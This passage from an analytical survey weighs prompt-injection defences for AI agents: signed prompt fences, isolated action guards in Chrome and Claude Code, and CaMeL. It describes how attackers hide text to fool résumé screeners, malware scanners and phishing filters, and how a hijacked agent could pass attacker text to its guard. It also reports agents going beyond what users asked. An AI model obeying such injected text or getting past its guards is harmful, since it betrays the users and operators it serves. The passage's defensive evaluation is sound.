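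A strong warning reduced the breach rate by 56 to 61 percentage points compared with no label, and a weak warning reduced it by a quarter to a half as much. The strong warning helped less when the message falsely claimed to come from the local user, although the effect varied between agent frameworks. The agent's memory affected the breach rate more than any label did, with records of earlier successes raising the rate and records of failures lowering it.

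Han doesn't extend these results to cryptographic authentication. Software that verified the sender could have detected the false claim about where the message came from, but the agent's response to a correctly labelled message would still have depended on the warning and on its memory.

### Prompt Fencing

*Prompt Fencing*, by Steven Peh of the consultancy Thoughtworks, uses real digital signatures. It divides a prompt into segments and encloses each in a "fence", a pair of tags with signed metadata. The metadata *M* gives the segment's type, such as instructions or content, and a rating of trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It can also include the source and the time. For a segment with content *C*, the signature is

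σ = Sign(private key, *H*(*C* ‖ *M*)).

In the email example, the application would sign the operator's instructions as trusted and the stranger's email as untrusted. The email's signature only prevents anyone from changing its text or rating unnoticed.

A gateway verifies every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. If all pass, it can remove the signatures, since the model doesn't need them. The model receives the segments, their ratings, and rules to follow only instructions in trusted segments. Peh states that the model should never check signatures itself. He also expects models to need training before they respect fences consistently.

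### The test of 300 injections

Peh tested the scheme on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025. The models rated 100 restaurant reviews, half of which contained text meant to change the rating. He ran each model three times with fences and three times without.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without fences | Attacks that succeeded with fences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
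| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Both | 260 of 300 (86.7%) | 0 of 300 |

Making and checking the fences took about 2 milliseconds per request, or 0.04% of the total running time.

The drop from 86.7% to zero doesn't show that signatures stop prompt injection, because the unfenced prompts also lacked the tags, the ratings and the rules about untrusted text. A model can't verify a signature, so it would probably have behaved the same way with unsigned tags, but Peh didn't test this. In Yang and colleagues' tokenizer tests, a one-sentence warning with no signature stopped most simple injections on a small model.

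The 300 attempts are also weaker evidence than 300 independent attempts would be, because Peh used the same 100 reviews in every run. If we count only the 50 reviews with injections as independent, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, compared with 1% for 300 independent attempts. The injections all belonged to one general type, and no attacker adapted them to the fences. Peh describes the results as a proof of concept and calls for larger tests.

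Peh tested the signatures separately, with one attack that tried to end the untrusted segment early and open a forged trusted one. The gateway rejected the prompt before it reached the model. One test is convincing here because an attacker without the key couldn't have made a valid signature. But ordinary software could also have prevented this attack by escaping the special characters in the review, so that its tags became plain text. Peh's format requires such escaping, but his prototype doesn't check for it. Rejecting the whole prompt also means that a stranger could stop the assistant from processing an email by including a fake tag in it.

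Signatures are more useful when one program fences a document and another puts it in a prompt days later. The second program can then check that nobody has altered the document or its rating in storage. But the signature doesn't cover the request or the segment's position, and the verification procedure doesn't check the segment's age. Someone with access to the storage could therefore reuse a genuine trusted segment in another prompt. They couldn't change its wording, so a leaked signature does less harm than a leaked secret word in Signed-Prompt. A stranger who can only write an email couldn't do this, because the segment's tags would break the fence around the email.

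The gateway also recognises a fence by its exact syntax, but the model may respond to anything that looks enough like one. Zhan and colleagues found that models responded to alternative spellings of chat markers. An imitation fence might therefore pass the gateway as ordinary text and still influence the model, but Peh didn't test this.

### Whether fences would protect a guard

Among the tests of these four schemes, Peh's comes closest to testing a guard. Like a content guard, a model that rates reviews reads a stranger's text and returns a short judgement that the stranger wants to change. But the injections were written as orders to the model, and the fences came with rules to ignore orders in untrusted text. Such a rule doesn't help against an email that imitates the format of the guard's task, and neither do untrained boundary tokens, as Kanwat found with Shieldstral.

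Training could make a model respect fences more reliably, as Peh hopes. *LTBD* (2026) works toward the same goal by learning delimiters from data while leaving the model unchanged, and describes the method as a simple and effective defence against prompt injection. A fence-aware guard would still need separate tests, with attacks that try to change its verdict.

### When software checks the action

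In Weng and colleagues' own design, software enforces a signed list of steps, so the design doesn't rely on the model to respect any mark. A member of staff signs the list in advance, and each step names a tool and limits its arguments. The signature covers the start of the list, and a hash chain links the steps so that nobody can alter or reorder them. The software releases one step at a time and rejects any tool call that doesn't match the current step.

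In one experiment, they optimised attacks against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 84% succeeded without a defence. With the software check in place, the model still proposed the attacker's tool call in 76% of cases, but the software rejected every such call.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) also reports separate results for defences inside the model and a check outside it. The defences inside the model resisted 94% of injections in a fixed test, but the paper argues that such defences can never provide a guarantee. The outside check blocked all 12 attempts by adaptive attackers to authorise an action. Twelve attempts alone would be weak evidence, but the paper also checked this property by exhaustive enumeration.

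On 30 simulated office tasks without attacks, the agent in Weng and colleagues' study passed 27% of the checkpoints with the software check and 33% without it. The design doesn't suit agents that have to choose their own steps. It also controls only tool calls, and on GPT-4o mini, 8.3% of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded, all of them in a scenario where the attacker only wanted the answer to mention a particular hotel.

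A guard's verdict is an answer of this kind. Nobody can sign the correct verdict on an email that hasn't arrived yet, so a content guard still has to read the email and judge it. An operator can, however, sign a rule in advance about who may receive the contract, for software to enforce.

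## Evidence from scanners and guards in use

People already hide text in résumés, malware, advertisements and phishing emails to influence AI screeners. Researchers and security companies have documented many attempts but seldom know whether one worked. Google and Anthropic have built guards that never receive the page an agent is reading, and Anthropic has published figures on how well its guard performs.

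### Résumés

Like a content guard, a program that screens résumés judges text that may have been written to manipulate it. The job site Indeed considered using language models to label how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, list 13 passages from real résumés that told any AI reader to rate the candidate highly. In every case they identified, the job seeker had hidden the text from human recruiters. The paper doesn't report how many résumés contained such text or whether any of it worked.

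The researchers measured the risk offline, with ten texts of their own. The labelling model gave each criterion a score from 0 to 4, where 0 meant that the résumé contained no evidence for it. In each experiment, the model labelled the same 50 pairs of job and job seeker with and without the added text. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount. They ran 1,200 experiments, one for each combination of five models, twelve ways of prompting, two answer formats and the ten texts.

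The attacks succeeded in 0.8% of the experiments on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and in 52.1% of those on GPT-4.1 mini. When the prompt had no tags or warnings, attacks succeeded in 34% to 54% of experiments. The best prompt enclosed the résumé in tags and, just before and after the résumé, warned the model that the candidate was trying to manipulate the result. This reduced the success rate to 4%, and all the remaining successes were on the smallest model. The prompt gave the warning even when there was no attack, and Akdemir and Levy didn't measure how it affected the overall quality of the labels. Their success rates count detectable shifts across a group of résumés, so they don't measure how often a single candidate would gain.

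Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* mentions a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden text in about 1% of them. It also describes a July 2026 court filing in which the plaintiff hid a request for any AI model to agree with the filing. The plaintiff was caught and sanctioned.

Injections seem to be far rarer on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. Including two smaller sources, they found 15,387 injections, 48 of which promoted a job candidate. Many others were defensive, such as attempts to stop AI companies from copying a site or to expose automated visitors.

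A content guard that flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 8 pages found to contain an injection. The true number of injected pages is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models that were summarising web pages rather than acting as guards. The models followed at most 8% of the injections, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

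### Malware, advertisements and phishing emails

Many security teams now use language models to check unfamiliar code, and malware authors have responded with techniques to evade these checks. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls these techniques "AI-analysis evasion."

Some attacks include text that asks for a favourable verdict. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes unfinished malware containing an instruction for any AI reader to report that it had found no malware. The company tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. Koi Security found similar text in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package posed as a programming aid and stole passwords and access keys from the computers it was installed on. According to The Hacker News (2025), users had downloaded it 18,988 times.

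An open-source security project had flagged an earlier version of the package in February 2024, but npm left it available, so the downloads don't show that the text fooled a scanner. Koi Security doesn't know whether the text ever worked, though it triggered the alarm in the company's own scanner.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement from December 2025 with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in a heading, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advertisement checker in use.

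In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform containing text meant to influence its AI-based detection. It then tested the effect of such text on seven models, using 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% in one condition. This is good evidence that such text can hide real malware from a weak model, though Cloudflare's staff, rather than attackers, had added it to the test scripts.

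Other attackers try to stop the scanner from returning a verdict. In June 2026 the security company JFrog examined a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. This version began with text of a kind that models are trained to refuse. A model that refuses to continue never reports the malware further down the file, and if the scanner treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the file passes. This is neither hijacking nor evasion as defined earlier, because the attacker hasn't changed the guard's task or made it misjudge the code.

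In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave the file to several models. Every set-up with Anthropic's Claude refused. Google's Gemini gave no answer through its API, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model also identified it. Cohen attributes the blocked answers to a separate safety layer around the model, because some of them had already begun to describe the suspicious code. This informal test of one file doesn't show that any scanner in use let the worm through.

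A gateway could handle refusals simply by treating a missing verdict as "unsafe" and stopping the file. Cohen recommends sending such files to other tools or to a person, and treating text aimed at a scanner as a sign of malice in itself. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an account of similar malware, according to which ordinary detection rules still work on it.

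IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails that contain long harmless texts, invisible to the recipient and meant to make an AI filter judge the whole message harmless. Unlike an instruction to the filter, a harmless text doesn't reveal the attacker's intent. The email security company Sublime Security saw a few dozen of these emails in one week. "We did not see it work," its threat detection engineer Luke Wescott said.

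These reports probably make the guards look better than they are, because security companies can describe only the attempts they noticed, and would miss a text that fooled every scanner. But the companies also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to present crude attempts as a growing threat.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

An operator can avoid much of this problem by isolating the guard, which means keeping untrusted text out of its input. The argument that a guard shares the agent's weakness applies only to guards that read the attacker's text.

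Google has built a guard for Chrome's agent, which clicks and types on websites for the user. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a planner model reads the web page and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the action, but not the page itself, and judges whether the action serves the user's goal.

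Suppose the user asks the agent to put a T-shirt in a shopping cart, and hidden text in a product review makes the planner propose sending a message to a stranger. The critic receives only the user's goal and a description of the proposed action. It can reject the message because adding a T-shirt to a cart doesn't require one. The planner then receives feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

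Chrome also has a content guard, a classifier that checks every page for injections while the planner works and can prevent actions based on a suspicious page. Ordinary software further restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, and the component that decides which sites are relevant doesn't read web content either. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a banking site, and the agent is meant to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

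Google has published no miss rate or false positive rate for the critic. Parker says that the company measures attack success in its own automated tests, but gives no results. Eight months later, Berschadski (2026) describes the same design in *Future Mode Part 2* and says the critic instantly vetoes a hijacked agent's action, but also gives no figures. The case for the critic therefore rests on its design, which rules out direct contact between the page and the critic. Only testing can show whether the critic makes good decisions from metadata alone.

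### One injected page in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most of the requests with two guards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what each guard does.

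Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to upgrade a software library. The agent needs to read the upgrade guide, but a stranger has edited that web page to include instructions for agents to send the project's passwords to an outside address.

1. The agent proposes to fetch the page. The action guard checks web fetches before they run, and this one fits the request, so it approves.
2. The page arrives, and the content guard scans it before the agent reads it. If the content guard suspects an injection, it adds a warning, but the agent still receives the page.
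3. The agent reads the page and any warning. If it ignores the stranger's text, the attack has failed. If it follows the text, it proposes a command that uploads the passwords.
4. Software removes the page, the agent's explanations and its descriptions of its tool calls from the record. The action guard receives only the user's messages and the tool calls themselves, including the proposed upload.
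5. In its first stage, the action guard answers with a single yes or no, and its prompt tells it to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.
6. If the second stage blocks the command, the agent is told why and can look for a safer way to finish the upgrade. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user.

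The action guard can block the upload without reading the page, because the programmer never asked the agent to send the passwords anywhere. The content guard is a much weaker barrier because it can only warn. If the page misleads the content guard, the agent gets no warning, but the action guard still checks the upload.

The action guard does not check file reads, code searches or edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that the user can review these edits afterwards through version control. An injected page could therefore lead the agent to alter the project's code without the guard checking the change.

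### Anthropic's miss and false-alarm rates

Anthropic tested the action guard, which ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real actions that an employee had rejected or someone had later flagged because the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

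| Measure | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can clear those but can't block any others. It removes most of the false alarms, but it also makes the guard miss about three times as many dangerous actions. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

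The 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The 52 actions came from an agent that went too far while trying to help, with no attacker involved, so the 17% isn't a miss rate for injections, let alone adaptive ones. Anthropic published no miss rate or false positive rate for the content guard.

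### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision by comparing the action guard with people.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands.

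The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped only by the testers or only by auto mode. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

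Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Yang found the same tendency among AI judges.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after more than 50 earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits Anthropic's data from ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People may examine a single plan carefully but approve commands without reading them after dozens of requests.

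But the study has several weaknesses as a measure of the guard. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and used it to justify a business decision. The study gives no false positive rate for either side, and a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It doesn't report how many different commands it used, so the 1,053 decisions may cover only a few commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and an action guard that reads only the request and the command should do best on those.

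The result is strong evidence that tired people are poor guards. It supports using auto mode in place of habitual clicking, but not in place of careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model rated the harm in each. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

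### Injection tests of auto mode

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the guards had almost nothing to stop and the test provides little evidence of how well they work.

The same evaluation is more informative about a competing product, OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Running GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex followed 19% of the injections when it had full access to the computer and 5.8% when its automatic reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of about 70%. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against either company's guards, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

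Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher running independent tests later that August got past auto mode in some of a small number of runs. Crosley also reports that Anthropic considers the mode a best-effort measure rather than a security guarantee.

### What an isolated guard can't know

Isolating a guard from tool results keeps out evidence as well as attacks. Suppose an agent proposes to cancel a job using a job number the user never mentioned. The number may have come from a genuine search result, or the agent may have made it up. Anthropic acknowledges that its action guard can't distinguish these cases, because it never receives tool results.

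The email assistant would have the same problem. The employee asks it to send the contract to a new partner, whose address is in one of the morning's messages. An isolated guard receives only her request and the proposed tool call, which contains an address she didn't type. It can't check whether the address came from the partner's message or the stranger's. Blocking every such call would often obstruct her work, but allowing them all would let a swapped address through.

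Anthropic's guard did worse on the test of overeager actions when the company also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent fewer chances to justify its actions. Leaving out the user's messages as well produced the lowest miss rate, but the guard then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

An operator can restore some of the missing context from sources that a stranger doesn't control. By August 2026, Anthropic's guard was receiving information from software about whether an upload's destination was public, private or trusted, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These additions were the main response to a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The guard's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12%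 to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the updated guard caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. For the email assistant, software could report whether the address was in the employee's contacts.

### Attacker-written text inside an action

An action guard that isn't given the page can still receive some of its text, because the agent can copy that text into the action it proposes. Tool calls take arguments such as the body of an email, a web address or the contents of a script. An assistant hijacked by the stranger's email can pass the stranger's words to the guard as the text of a reply.

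Software can't delete an action's arguments from the guard's input, because they determine what the action does. A guard that didn't read a script couldn't judge the danger of running it. Anthropic instructs its guard to examine any script that the agent has written and wants to run. An attacker may have influenced that script, so the guard could again be hijacked or evaded, and signing its verdict wouldn't correct the mistake.

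The attack is still harder than one on a content guard, because the stranger has to take over the agent first and then get it to reproduce text that misleads a second model with different instructions. The action must also look like something the user wanted. Anthropic argues that getting past both guards is much harder than getting past either one alone. This is plausible, but none of its published figures measures this kind of attack separately.

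Chrome's critic may be exposed in the same way. Parker says that the critic sees no "unfiltered" untrusted content and that the web can't poison it "directly", but doesn't list what the metadata includes. If it includes the address of the next page or the text to be typed, a hijacked planner could use these to pass an attacker's text to the critic.

An attack can also reach the guard through user messages. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a second agent, which receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. A hijacked agent could therefore write instructions that look to the guard like the user's own. To prevent this, auto mode checks the instructions before the handoff, when it can still compare them with what the user said. It also reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results, but it can then only add a warning.

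A stricter gateway could give the guard only facts that software computes, such as the tool's name, the number of recipients and whether each is a known contact. None of the stranger's text would reach the guard, but the guard also couldn't distinguish a polite reply from one that contains the text of a confidential contract.

### CaMeL and the dual-model design

The isolated guards in Chrome and Claude Code check an agent that chooses its actions with untrusted text in its context. A stricter approach keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. Parker says two such designs, the dual-model design and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, partly inspired Chrome's critic.

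Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. It uses one model with tools that never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries data between them. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the design works like this:

1. The model with tools reads her request and calls the search tool.
2. The software stores the messages under a label, such as `$mail`, and tells this model only that `$mail` now exists.
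3. The model asks for a summary of `$mail`.
4. The software gives the messages to the model without tools, and stores its answer as `$summary`.
5. The model with tools asks the software to display `$summary`, and the employee reads it.

If the stranger's email tells the assistant to delete the mailbox, the only model that reads the instruction cannot delete anything, though the stranger can still corrupt the summary.

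The stranger can also corrupt data that a later action uses. If the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in the partner's email, the model without tools has to find the address, and an injection could make it return the stranger's address instead. The model with tools would then send the contract to `$address` without reading the address itself.

CaMeL is designed to close this gap. One model turns the employee's request into a short program before any email is opened, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's rules. A rule might allow a contract to go only to addresses that the employee typed or that are in her contacts. The address from the email fails this check however convincing the email was,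 and the interpreter can block the call or ask the employee.

CaMeL uses fixed rules to make decisions that Chrome's critic leaves to a model's judgement. CaMeL's protection depends on the program, the records and the rules being correct, but not on any model recognising an attack.

Both designs make the agent less useful because the planning model can't react to what it hasn't read. The employee can ask for a summary of a message, but if she asks the agent to do whatever her manager requests in an email, some model must read the email before it can choose the actions. A programming agent has this problem at almost every step, since the next command usually depends on the last error message. The designers can let the planning model read such text, which exposes it to injection again, or they can limit the agent to tasks whose steps it can work out in advance.

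CaMeL also requires someone to write rules for every tool. When the rules don't cover a legitimate action, CaMeL either refuses it or asks the employee for permission. If the requests become frequent, the employee may start approving them as automatically as the testers in Anthropic's study did. Weng and colleagues' signed lists of steps restrict an agent in a similar way, and the agent did slightly worse on office tasks with them.
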